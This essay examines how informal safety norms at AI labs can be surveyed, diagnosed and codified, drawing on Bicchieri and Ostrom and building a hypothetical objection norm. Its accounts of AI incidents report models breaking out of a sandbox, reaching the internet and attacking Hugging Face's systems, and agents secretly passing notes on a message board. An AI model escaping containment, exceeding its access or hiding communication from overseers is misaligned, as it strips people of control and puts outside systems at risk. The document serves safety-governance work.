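# Codifying, attributing and auditing informal safety norms in AI labs

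## What informal safety norms are and why outsiders want to check them

Informal safety norms are a group's shared expectations about how its members should keep their work safe. Members uphold them by approving or disapproving of one another's conduct. Nobody issues these norms, and few people write them down. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, depend on them alongside their official rules. For example, colleagues may expect an engineer who notices something odd to speak up, and a manager to stop and listen.

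The unwritten side of AI safety work became a public issue in October 2026. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in *The Atlantic*, in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". During his three and a half years at the company, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI assesses and manages severe risks from its models. Yet in passages reprinted by the newsletter thezvi, he argued that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture.

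### Robinson's complaints and OpenAI's reply

Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards in response. In a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he granted that this had worked well for chatbots, but he thinks it fails for systems that take actions in the world. He argues that finding faults by letting them happen "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*), and that the failures get worse as the systems get more capable.

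He had two recent incidents in mind. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Then in September, a model in training got out of its sandbox, a closed computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, a human reviewer acknowledged the monitoring alert on Slack within three minutes. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand. That delay is more worrying than the model's mild use of its access, which was to send a chatbot at least 20 queries, including one asking for the capital of France.

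According to the Israeli newspaper Globes' account of the essay, *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, Robinson also pointed to OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which had admitted that faulty settings had switched off some of its safeguards. He attributed the lapses at both companies to an industry that moves fast and improvises.

He also complained that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft safe, running nuclear reactors or preventing financial collapse. He gave up on reforming the company from inside because, he said, staff were so busy getting from one launch to the next that they had almost no time to think about larger changes, let alone make them. He asked AI companies to bring in safety expertise from those fields. He also said that, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, new science is needed to ensure that models behave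 safely when nobody is watching.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*). OpenAI also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring (Mint, *'No place to grow artificial minds'*).

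Some evidence supports the reply. After the September breakout, OpenAI paused training with tool use on its most capable models. Mediafax's *Un responsabil cu siguranța de la OpenAI a demisionat* reported that, in the week Robinson announced his resignation, the company dropped the release of a new model because researchers had raised safety problems during internal tests. But the spokesperson was answering a somewhat different charge. Robinson's claim was about the level of care in ordinary work: whom the company hires, how much time people have, and whether anyone has made sure that the automatic stop works. A company could occasionally pause and still fall short on all of these.

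Robinson is one witness, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. But Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, had already made a similar complaint when he left in May 2024, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. The reaction from people with no resignation to justify is more telling. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct", by which he meant that AI had not adopted enough professional safety engineering from other fields. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted helping to spread the phrase "iterative deployment", because it had given licence to sloppiness. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" disagreed, arguing that if further scaling has become too dangerous, iterative deployment is how everyone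 found out. That may well be right about the past, but Robinson had mostly conceded that already.

### Norms, policies, habits and convictions

"Culture" is a loose term, so anyone who wants to check a lab's culture has to break it into smaller parts. For example, they could ask why the reviewer acknowledged the September alert so quickly, within three minutes.

Perhaps it was habit, and the reviewer keeps Slack open and answers everything at once. A habit is regular behaviour. If the reviewer dropped it, colleagues might not notice, and they would have no reason to complain if they did.

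The reviewer may instead have acted from personal conviction, believing that it is wrong to leave a safety alert waiting at any company. Strong convictions can still have little effect on a group. Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until February 2026, wrote on leaving that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

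The company might instead have a written policy that reviewers must acknowledge alerts within, say, five minutes. People could then cite the policy, and somebody would have the authority to enforce it. OpenAI, for example, dismissed three researchers for violating its policies on sensitive information, which Mint mentions alongside Robinson's departure.

The remaining possibility is an informal norm. The reviewers expect quick replies from one another, each knows that the others do, and anyone who lets an alert sit for an hour is scolded at lunch. Nobody has written the rule down, and breaking it carries no formal penalty. It is still a norm rather than a habit because the group thinks a slow reviewer has done something wrong.

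All four explanations fit the same three-minute timestamp, but they have different consequences when circumstances change. If the reviewer leaves, the habit and the conviction leave too, whereas a norm can survive as long as the remaining reviewers pass it on. Mixtures are also common. A norm may support a policy or work against it, as when everyone knows that a form exists but also that no one who is taken seriously fills it in.

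A written policy also has a rule-giver, meaning a person or body with recognised authority to issue, interpret, change or waive it. For severe risks at OpenAI, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group comes close to this role. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI had consolidated "all governance" of safety under that committee, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. An employee who is unsure what a written policy requires can therefore ask its rule-giver. An informal norm usually has no rule-giver, so nobody can settle what it covers or grant an exception for an urgent case, but nobody can quietly repeal it in a meeting either.

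Leaders can still influence norms without issuing a written policy. When OpenAI employees raised concerns after the company took on Pentagon contracts, chief executive Sam Altman brought up two military operations and told them "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. He was talking about foreign policy, so the remark probably shouldn't be read as a rule about safety testing. But staff who heard it may have drawn conclusions about which objections are welcome.

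Such norms are part of an organisation's safety culture, the attitudes, expectations and habits that determine how much weight it gives to safety in practice. The term comes from the nuclear industry, where advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced it after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. In 1991 they defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which establishes that, "as an overriding priority", nuclear plant safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance". By this definition, a plant where staff care equally about safety and output does not have a safety culture, because safety is not the overriding priority.

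The definition covers the attitudes and conduct of both individuals and organisations, which are hard to check as a whole, partly because inspectors cannot observe attitudes. An informal norm is easier to check because it specifies what people in an organisation are expected to do in a given situation.

Robinson's picture of a good safety culture relies heavily on redundancy. In the interview with WBOI, he gave the example of an airport mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box, but does no harm because fail-safes catch the mistake. Such fail-safes depend on culture as well as engineering. An automatic stop is valuable because it works regardless of the reviewer's mood, but somebody has to insist on building it, test it, and delay other work until it functions. Whether people do those things when a launch is close depends a good deal on what their colleagues expect.

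Labs publish some of their written rules in safety frameworks, which are public accounts of how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one example. Saying that OpenAI "committed itself" in that document treats the company as what philosophers of group agency call a collective agent, a group organised so that it can form its own judgements and act on them. An industry with no shared way of making decisions is a non-agent group, and it is much less clear what it would mean for such a group to commit itself to something. In an audit, someone independent of the work compares evidence of what people did against benchmarks, called audit criteria, and reports a conclusion.

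### How rules and norms come apart

Suppose a lab's framework requires a safety report with every major launch, and the lab has published accurate reports for all twelve of its major launches. Suppose also that everyone at the lab understands that launch dates do not move. A researcher who finds something alarming in the final week will describe it candidly in the report, and the launch will go ahead. Nobody has broken a rule, but the understanding about dates is dangerous and isn't written in any document.

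Robinson described something close to this in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. According to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026), he said that OpenAI kept training and deploying models while publishing warnings about them. His complaint does not depend on OpenAI having violated its own framework, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to make labs safe by holding them to their published commitments.

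A rule usually requires only a minimum action, and people's norms determine how much thought they put into it. If OpenAI's only rule for the September alert had been to acknowledge it within five minutes, the reviewer would have complied by acknowledging it in three, even though the run continued. Rules also depend on people to invoke them. A lab may have an excellent procedure for halting a launch once someone files a formal concern, but it won't be used if nobody wants to be the person who delayed the launch.

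Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, goes further and argues that people determined to game a set of rules can always do so, so there is no hope unless people follow "the spirit of the rules". He still disagrees with Robinson's emphasis and insists that rules, laws and culture are all needed. He doubts that even the culture of a well-run airport would be enough for systems much smarter than people.

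Good norms can also exist without being written down. Members of a small research team may all understand that nobody launches an experiment until the colleague who was worried about it is satisfied. New members learn this in their first weeks by watching. No handbook mentions it, and the team might be slightly insulted if somebody proposed adding it.

A norm of this sort could explain why OpenAI dropped a model after its researchers raised problems. The written framework working as intended, or one executive's judgement that day, could explain it equally well. Outsiders cannot tell which from news reports, and they are generally in this position. They can read the frameworks, and they can read resignation essays and company statements, which slant in opposite and predictable directions. They can also talk to staff, which is how Mowshowitz came to think that Anthropic has a much stronger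 safety culture than OpenAI, though one that many people at Anthropic do not share. His impression may be accurate, but a regulator could not do much with it.

Turnover makes checking these norms somewhat more urgent. Infobae counts at least 14 senior people who left OpenAI during 2026, including the heads of safety systems and AI ethics. We can infer little from that count about the norms they worked under. But an expectation that was never written down may be lost when the people who hold it leave, and an outsider who can read only the published framework would see no change.

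Under an accord with the White House, six large AI companies have now promised to hire outside auditors. One US state, Illinois, has made outside audits a legal requirement.

### The objection norm

An auditor needs a benchmark to compare conduct against, and an unwritten norm does not come with one. A hypothetical example shows what it would take to supply one. In this example, a lab has an unwritten norm, here called the objection norm, that no large training run starts while a safety researcher's objection is unanswered.

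Suppose a training lead at an AI lab has a run scheduled for Monday. On Friday afternoon, a safety researcher posts that nobody has retested the sandbox since the last software update. The lead holds the run until somebody replies with a new test result or a reason why the old test still applies. No policy requires the lead to wait, and nobody remembers deciding that people should. But the lead knows that everyone in the research group would think badly of a lead who went ahead.

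Before outsiders could check the objection norm, someone would have to establish that it exists. Leads may hold their runs only because this researcher is senior and well liked, or because the computing cluster is usually busy on Mondays. To call the practice a norm, one would want to know whether people expect it of each other, and whether they still do when the objector is new and the run is already late.

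Writing the norm down raises questions that staff had been using good sense to answer case by case, such as how large a "large run" is, who counts as a safety researcher, and whether "I read this and I disagree" counts as an answer. If the drafters are careless, "thanks, noted" will also count as an answer, and the written rule will be weaker than the practice it replaced. Staff may also disagree about whether anyone can waive the norm in an emergency, and because nobody issued it, none of them has the authority to decide.

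It must also be clear who is responsible for upholding the norm. If a run starts despite an unanswered objection, the failure might belong to the lead who started it, the manager who set the deadline, or the company that rewarded both of them for speed.

The last task is checking the norms, and an auditor would start with the record of objections and replies. If the record for the past year is empty, it could mean that nobody at the lab was worried, or that people had worries but thought it unwise to raise them.

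## How to find out which unwritten norms a lab has

To interpret a lack of recorded objections, an investigator has to find out what staff think, and especially what they think their colleagues think. If most staff believe their colleagues would resent an objection, people probably had worries and kept quiet.

This work is necessary because groups often lack norms that would help them. A lab that trains dangerous systems would benefit from the objection norm, but that doesn't show the lab has developed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, the purpose a norm serves is usually not the reason it emerged, and many norms persist although they are inefficient and widely unpopular.

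### Bicchieri's conditions

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri developed what is now the dominant account of social norms, which is her name for informal ones. She set it out in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Her definition involves a rule, a type of situation and a population. For the objection norm, the rule is to wait until somebody has answered the objection, the situation is that a large run is ready and an objection is open, and the population is the lab's research staff. The rule is a social norm among the staff if enough of them meet two conditions:

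1. They know that the rule exists and that it applies in this situation.
2. They prefer to follow it, on condition that they believe (a) that enough of their colleagues follow it and (b) that enough of their colleagues expect them to follow it.

Bicchieri calls belief (a) an empirical expectation and belief (b) a normative expectation. Some people will follow the rule only if they also think that colleagues might punish a breach, for example by gossiping about it. She doesn't set a number for "enough", because the number differs from person to person.

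A practice is a social norm only if people's preference for following it depends on what others do and expect. If the training lead who delays Monday's run would still wait after learning that every other lead starts on schedule and that nobody minds, they are acting from conviction. If they would then start the run, they had been following a social norm.

A norm can also exist without anyone following it. On Bicchieri's definition, a norm exists if enough people would follow it given the right expectations, but they follow it only if they have those expectations. A lab could therefore have a norm of waiting for objections before starting a run, even though leads repeatedly start runs early because each thinks, perhaps wrongly, that the others have stopped waiting.

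Some simple game theory explains why expectations matter so much. Suppose two leads share a computing cluster, and each has an open objection. They would both prefer a lab where everyone waits to one where nobody does, but each gains most by starting while the other waits. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Bicchieri compares how a purely self-interested person and a norm follower would rank the four outcomes:

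| Outcome | Self-interested lead | Norm-following lead |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 2nd | 1st |
| This lead starts, the other waits | 1st | 3rd |
| Both start | 3rd | 2nd |
| This lead waits, the other starts | 4th | 4th |

The self-interested lead does better by starting, whatever the other lead does. The norm follower does better by doing the same as the other lead, whether that is waiting or starting. With two norm followers, both waiting and both starting are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each lead expects of the other. A lab could therefore go from careful to careless because those expectations changed, even if nobody's values did.

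### Norms as shared attitudes

Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood argue instead, in *Explaining Norms* (2013), that norms are clusters of normative attitudes, such as the judgement that people ought to do something and the readiness to resent those who don't. A group has a norm when a significant proportion of its members hold the attitude and a significant proportion know that the others do. The norm can exist even if nobody complies with it, and nobody's willingness to comply has to depend on their colleagues.

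The two accounts agree about many cases but disagree about shared convictions. Suppose everyone at a small lab thinks it wrong to start a run while an objection is unanswered, everyone knows the others think so, and each would wait even if no one else did. Brennan and his co-authors would say the lab has a norm. Bicchieri would call it a shared moral rule, because no one's conduct depends on what they expect of other people.

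Bicchieri and *Explaining Norms* also differ on rules that hardly anyone believes in. Suppose that nearly everyone at a lab privately thinks launch dates should move when a test goes badly, but each person believes the others would blame whoever caused the delay, so launch dates never move. Keeping to the launch date can then be a social norm for Bicchieri, who gives the example of women who dislike wearing a veil but wear it because each believes the others think she ought to. On the *Explaining Norms* definition, the lab has only a widespread mistaken belief about what colleagues think, and no such norm, because hardly anyone holds the required attitude.

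Bicchieri's conclusion seems more useful in the launch-date case, because the understanding about dates is dangerous whether or not anyone endorses it. Her account also requires more evidence, since a survey has to ask people both what they think is right and what they think their colleagues think is right. Their answers will usually also show whether the lab has a norm in the other sense.

Some philosophers reject the approach that both accounts share, which is to define norms by the attitudes and preferences of individuals. Lawless argues against it in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, with Bicchieri as his main example. If he is right, a survey of individuals can still be good evidence of a norm, just as a temperature reading can be evidence of an infection, but the norm would not consist of their answers.

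### What to ask the staff

Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, turned the theory into a survey. They were studying child marriage, which some scholars had variously called a social norm, a custom and a convention without any theory behind the labels. The usual surveys asked what people knew, what they approved of and what they did, but typically left out what people believed about one another. The paper recommends asking about at least five things. For the objection norm, the questions might be:

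- **Conduct:** "The last time somebody objected to a run of yours, had anyone answered them before it started?"
- **Practical reasons:** "What does a lead gain or lose by waiting?"
- **Private belief:** "Should a run wait until somebody has answered the objection?"
- **Belief about colleagues' conduct:** "Of the last ten runs that drew an objection, how many waited for an answer?"
- **Belief about colleagues' opinions:** "Out of 100 colleagues, how many think that a run should wait?"

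If leads mention that the cluster is always busy on Mondays, they may be waiting out of convenience. If they have strong private beliefs and little interest in what others do, the practice looks like a moral rule. If they have no strong reasons of their own but believe that most leads wait, the practice is probably some kind of norm. It is probably a social norm if they also believe that colleagues think they should wait. Otherwise they are just doing what others do, like drivers keeping to the same side of the road. Bicchieri and colleagues treat these diagnoses as provisional because one person can have several motives at once.

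Researchers can easily conflate the questions. *Determinants of hand hygiene compliance among nurses in US hospitals* (2020) adapted Bicchieri's questions to find out whether norms influence how nurses clean their hands. But its definition of a social norm includes the nurse's own belief that she ought to do it. That definition wouldn't cover a nurse who cleans her hands only because the rest of the ward would think badly of her if she didn't, although Bicchieri means to include people like her.

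*Enabling Factors for Sustaining Open Defecation-Free Communities in Rural Indonesia* (2017) separated the two beliefs about other people more clearly. Interviewers asked villagers to think of ten people in their village and estimate how many came from households that always used a latrine, then how many thought people should use one because it was the right thing to do. For each village, the researchers reported the share of respondents who answered eight or more. Asking for a number has an advantage over asking whether "most people" agree, because an investigator can compare the number with the true count.

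The survey also has to reach the people whose conduct and opinions matter to the decision-maker, a group Bicchieri and colleagues call the "reference network". A training lead may give great weight to what the other leads and the head of research do and think, and little to the policy team. If half the respondents are on the policy team, the survey could show strong support for waiting among people who have no influence on when runs start.

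Investigators should also ask about past disapproval. *Diagnosing norms and norm change in rural Bangladesh* (2023) treats sanctions, the ways people reward or punish one another, as a key indicator that a social norm exists. An interviewer could say, "Tell me about the last time a run started despite an objection. Who complained, and what did they say?" People can exaggerate their principles more easily than they can invent an argument that several colleagues would remember. However, a norm that everyone follows produces no such stories, so their absence is only weak evidence that the norm doesn't exist.

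### Whether expectations change what people do

A lead may believe that colleagues wait and expect others to wait, but those beliefs may have no effect on what the lead does. To find out whether they do, an investigator has to vary the expectations and see whether the behaviour changes. Nobody will do this with real training runs, but short invented stories, called vignettes, are a reasonable substitute.

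Suppose the story is that Alex leads a run due to start on Monday, and on Friday a newly hired researcher objects. Each reader also learns whether other leads at Alex's lab usually wait and whether colleagues would mind if Alex went ahead. Varying these two details makes four versions, so each would go to 30 people in a staff of 120. If 26 out of 30 predict that Alex will wait when the other leads wait and colleagues would mind, but only 10 out of 30 predict it when neither is true, then expectations probably matter at this lab. If the predictions barely differ, the staff may think of waiting as a matter of conscience. Asking about Alex also means people don't have to admit anything about themselves.

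Direct questions about private belief are more awkward, because people tend to give the answer that sounds proper. Bicchieri and colleagues suggest randomised response, in which everyone secretly tosses a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and says yes whatever they think if it lands tails. Suppose the question is whether it is acceptable to start a run while an objection is open, and 102 of 120 people think it isn't. About half of the 102 will toss heads and say no, so the investigator should see around 51 noes and can double that to estimate the true number. Nobody can tell whether any particular yes was sincere. With only 120 people, though, chance will often put the estimate off by about ten in either direction.

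Asking people about their colleagues has a different weakness, because respondents have little reason to think hard before guessing. Some experimenters therefore pay for correct guesses, though others have found that paying makes little difference.

It is harder to design a survey around respondents' fear. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote to its safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say they acted "within the working norms of the time" when they dealt with outside safety organisations. OpenAI says they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Both statements could be true if the staff's norms were looser than the policies. A survey in September could have helped test the researchers'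 claim by asking colleagues whether they thought it acceptable to show outside evaluators material with the sensitive details removed.

The same survey in late October would have been much less informative about the norms in September. The letter describes former colleagues as afraid to speak and left "guessing where the line is". Some would hide their opinions, and others might have changed their minds about what colleagues expect. A lab that wants to know its norms should ask before a dispute, and again at intervals.

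### What surveys have found

People can badly misjudge one another even on simple questions. Bicchieri's chapter cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them said they would rent an apartment to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only 50% of other landlords would. Some may have overstated their own willingness.

A laboratory experiment by Bicchieri and Alex Chavez reduced that problem by using real money. One participant, the proposer, received $10 and could split it equally with a second participant, keep $8 and offer $2, or let a coin decide between those two splits. The second participant, the responder, could accept the result or reject it, in which case neither got anything. The experimenters asked responders what they thought proposers would do and which options were fair. They also asked proposers to guess what the responders had called fair,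 and paid $1 for each correct guess. Bicchieri and colleagues report these results:

| | Equal split | $8 and $2 | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers who chose it | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Responders' average guess | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| Responders who called it fair | 100% | 22% | 52% |
| Proposers' average guess | 100% | 10% | 79% |

Responders thought that more than twice as many proposers would take the selfish option as did. Proposers overestimated how many people would accept a coin flip as fair. This mistake was convenient for them because the coin gave them a chance at $8, and the more support they expected for it, the more likely they were to choose it. Leads at a lab might similarly overestimate how many colleagues would accept "thanks, noted" as an answer to an objection.

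These are games among strangers for small sums. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* (2026) argues that calling such experiments measures of social norms is an overstatement, and that they only clarify how people's beliefs about norms relate to their behaviour. This seems right, and it is a reason to check a survey against what people do at work.

For the objection norm, a lab's records could show when each objection was raised, when it was answered and when the run started. Public announcements are a poorer source. For example, thezvi quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on hold while it tested safeguards. That is solid evidence of caution, but one executive could have ordered the delay, so an investigator would also want to know who first raised the problem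 and how people treated them afterwards.

### The objection norm in figures

Suppose an investigator surveys all 120 research staff at the invented lab. Of these, 102 think a run should wait for an answer to a safety objection, and 48 believe most of their colleagues think so. The lab's records show 12 objections in the past year, 9 of them answered before the run started.

The 102 people's answers are evidence of what 85% of the staff privately believe. The answers show that the rule would be popular, but not that anyone follows it.

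The 48 people (40%) are right about their colleagues, and their beliefs are evidence of normative expectations. The other 72 are mistaken or unsure. Even if all 48 favour waiting themselves, another 54 people think a run should wait but don't realise that most of the lab agrees with them.

The 9 answered objections are evidence of conduct, but 12 cases are too few to estimate the lab's usual rate precisely. A lab that usually answers half of its objections in time, or nine-tenths of them, could still answer 75% in a single year. The 12 also include only recorded objections. If 72 people aren't confident that their colleagues would back them, some of them have probably kept an objection to themselves. It would help to know how colleagues reacted to the 3 runs that went ahead. If they complained each time, the lab seems to have a norm that leads sometimes break. If nobody remarked on it, leads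 may have answered the other 9 objections only when answering was easy.

On the *Explaining Norms* view, whether the lab has the norm depends on whether 40% is a significant enough proportion to know about the attitude that 85% hold. On Bicchieri's view, it depends on how many people would wait if they expected others to wait and to want them to wait. The vignettes could show this, but these three figures can't. Whichever view is right, the practice is in a weak position because too few people believe that their colleagues support it.

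In this situation, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, people privately hold similar views, but each believes that the others think differently. Here it weakens a norm that most people like, whereas in the cases Bicchieri usually discusses, it sustains one that most people dislike. In those cases, everyone conforms in public and takes everyone else's conformity as sincere.

Suppose a lead under pressure starts a run on Monday with an objection still open. Most of the staff disapprove, but more than half of those who disapprove don't realise they are in the majority, so they say nothing. The lead takes their silence as consent. Two other leads, who had been holding their own runs because they expected criticism, notice that none came and start them. New employees who watch this learn that objections are a formality. By the end of the month, the norm against starting runs with open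 objections could be gone, although 102 people still think it was a good one. If 100 people had known how many colleagues agreed with them, somebody would probably have complained on Monday morning.

The obvious remedy is to tell everyone the result. Bicchieri and colleagues recommend this when people are mistaken about what others believe, and a lab could do it with one email. A petition can have a similar effect. The dismissed OpenAI researchers mention *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that 394 of the company's employees signed. Employees who privately agreed with it then had a good idea of how many colleagues did too.

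Before sending the email, though, the lab should check that the 102 answered sincerely. Staff who know that the safety team is running the survey may say that runs should wait because that is the respectable answer, but be more candid about their colleagues. In that case, much of the gap between 102 and 48 would come from politeness, and 48 would be closer to the truth. If randomised response gave an estimate of 95, the lab could announce the result with some confidence. If it gave 60, weak support would be a bigger problem than staff not knowing what their colleagues think, and announcing that half the staff don't support the norm might end it.

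### Norms that make a lab less safe

The same methods can uncover harmful norms. Asking people whether they break safety rules won't reveal many of these norms, because people who follow a harmful norm usually think they are behaving normally.

The best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. A rubber seal called an O-ring failed in cold weather, and all seven crew members died. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart et al., 2026) points out that some people at NASA and its contractors already knew about the risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying why NASA launched anyway, and called her explanation the normalisation of deviance.

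After early shuttle flights, engineers found damage to the seals that the design wasn't supposed to allow. They analysed it, concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and approved the next flight. As the shuttle kept coming back safely, the damage began to seem normal. Engineers then compared new damage with what they had accepted before instead of with the original design. Each decision looked reasonable to the people making it, and they were mostly following their organisation's procedures.

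The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, objected that it would be too cold. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled them. The engineers had received an answer before the launch, so the episode would have satisfied a loosely worded norm about objections. The harm came from a different unwritten norm, that engineers had to prove a launch unsafe before anyone would stop it. Anyone surveying a lab should therefore ask what people there expect of an objector, for instance whether a researcher with a strong suspicion but no data would get a hearing.

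Kroll and colleagues think the preconditions for such disasters are widespread in information technology, including cultures of "no bad news" and permanent rush work. They recommend, among other things, that organisations accept and reward curmudgeons, people who can't stop finding fault. They are dismissive of worries about hypothetical future AI, but their points about organisations don't depend on that view.

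Something like normalisation may have happened at OpenAI before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the company's agents had been passing notes to one another for months. On several occasions, including one in late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and decided not to stop work or tell anyone more senior. OpenAI has since admitted that early signs of misbehaviour "could have triggered an earlier response" (ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*). The team may have got used to odd behaviour that had so far done no harm, or they may simply have misjudged it. To tell which, one would need to ask what they thought colleagues would say if they had raised the alarm.

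Gioino also reports that Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI says labs often run their models internally without key safeguards. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Testers can have a good reason to turn safeguards off, since they may want to know what a model can do without them. This becomes a harmful norm if people get so used to it that nobody asks what is protecting the outside world while they are off. An investigator could look for this drift by asking long-serving staff what would have stopped a test two years ago but wouldn't today.

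The clearest evidence of pressure to release on time comes from emails that The New York Times obtained. Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees warned top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the report, carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), executives replied, without addressing the monitoring, that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on schedule.

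This reflects badly on the executives, but it doesn't yet establish a norm. An investigator would also want to know whether other employees thought the reply was normal, and whether they became less willing to send such emails. The investigator could ask employees, "Would you think badly of a colleague who delayed a launch over a doubt they couldn't prove?" and "Out of 100 colleagues, how many would?" If few people say yes to the first question but most give a high number for the second, the pressure comes partly from employees misjudging what their colleagues think, and publishing the answers should relieve some of it. It won't relieve all of it if executives do hold delays against people, because staff worry most about executives' opinions on release dates.

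## How to turn a practice into a written rule

Most research staff at the invented lab support the objection norm, but many don't realise that their colleagues do too. Writing the norm down would help, because staff could then read what the lab expects of a training lead instead of guessing. To codify a norm is to state it in a fixed text that specifies who must do what, and when. To write that text, the staff would have to settle questions they had been answering case by case.

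Political scientists have a good tool for finding those questions. *A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) shows how to break statements about conduct into a few standard parts. Elinor Ostrom revised the method in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*.

### The five parts

In the revised version, Ostrom (2005) lists five parts:

- **Attributes:** the people or organisations that the statement applies to.
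- **Deontic:** the word "may", "must" or "must not".
- **Aim:** the action or outcome in question.
- **Conditions:** when and where the statement applies.
- **Or else:** the consequence that the group has set for a breach.

A statement without attributes applies to everyone in the group, and one without conditions applies always and everywhere. Every statement has an aim. The deontic and the "or else" are optional, and their presence or absence determines what kind of statement it is:

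| Kind | Parts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared strategy | Attributes, aim, conditions | Training leads wait for an answer when somebody objects to a large run. |
| Norm | The same, plus a deontic | Training leads must wait for an answer when somebody objects to a large run. |
| Rule | The same, plus an "or else" | Training leads must wait for an answer when somebody objects to a large run, or else the head of research will stop it. |

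Ostrom's example of a shared strategy is that when a phone call drops, the person who made it calls back. This saves both people trouble, but neither has a duty to do it. Her example of a norm is a sign on an office microwave that tells users to clean up their own mess. The instruction is written down, but the sign doesn't state a penalty for ignoring it. A line in a staff handbook that people can ignore without consequence is likewise a norm in the grammar, even though it would be called a rule in ordinary speech.

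Adding the words "or else" isn't enough to make a rule either. Ostrom gives the example of a village that fines people whose animals trample the irrigation channels. The fine counts as an "or else" only if the village decided on it collectively, somebody is allowed to collect it (taking a neighbour's money is normally forbidden), and somebody has the job of watching the channels. Many corporate policies that threaten "disciplinary action" would fail this test because nobody has the job of looking for breaches.

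*The Grammar of Institutions* (2008), a critique with nearly the same title as the original paper, argues that this way of separating norms from rules is ambiguous because almost any norm has some "or else". For example, a lead who ignores an objection gets scolded at lunch. Ostrom can reply that nobody decided collectively on the scolding. But if the leads agree that anyone who starts a run too early buys the drinks on Friday, and they all monitor one another, that arrangement might pass all of Ostrom's tests, although few people would call it a company rule. The boundary is blurry, but it is still useful to ask who chose the consequence and who has to impose it.

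### Writing out the objection norm

The unwritten norm was that no large training run starts while a safety researcher's objection is unanswered. It has an aim (starting a run), two conditions (the run is large and an objection is open) and an implied "must not". It doesn't say who must obey, so by default it binds everybody, and each person may assume that someone else is checking. The drafters at the invented lab give the duty to the training lead, who decides when a run starts.

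The drafters then have to decide who may object. Ostrom points out that a statement about people in a certain position, such as "safety researcher", depends on other rules about who gets that position. If only the safety team could object, an executive could silence a critic by moving them to another team, and an engineer who knew that the sandbox was broken couldn't use the rule. Letting everybody object will produce some frivolous objections, but the lab recorded only 12 objections of any kind last year, so it can handle a few more. The drafters also decide that objectors, unlike the engineers before the Challenger launch, don't have to prove their case.

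"Large" could mean expensive or dangerous. The drafters include any run that costs more than $1 million, because cost is easy to check in advance. They also include any run in which the model can execute code, because Friday's objection was about a sandbox that nobody had retested, and a model can escape from a faulty sandbox during a cheap run too.

Deciding what counts as an answer is harder. If the lead decides, a reply like "thanks, noted" will be enough. Letting the objector decide gives every employee a veto over the lab's biggest projects, and managers will soon look for ways around it. The drafters settle on a reply from somebody outside the training team, and the head of safety judges whether it is adequate if the objector isn't satisfied.

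The drafters let the head of research make exceptions, but only publicly. Some of the staff will see this as a loss, and they have a point, because the old norm had no official way out. The finished text reads:

1. Any employee or contractor may object to a large run by describing in the objection log what could go wrong. They do not have to prove that it will.
2. The training lead must not start or resume a large run while an objection to it is unanswered.
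3. A run is large if the model can execute code during it, or if its planned computing cost is more than $1 million. Runs that belong to the same experiment count as one run.
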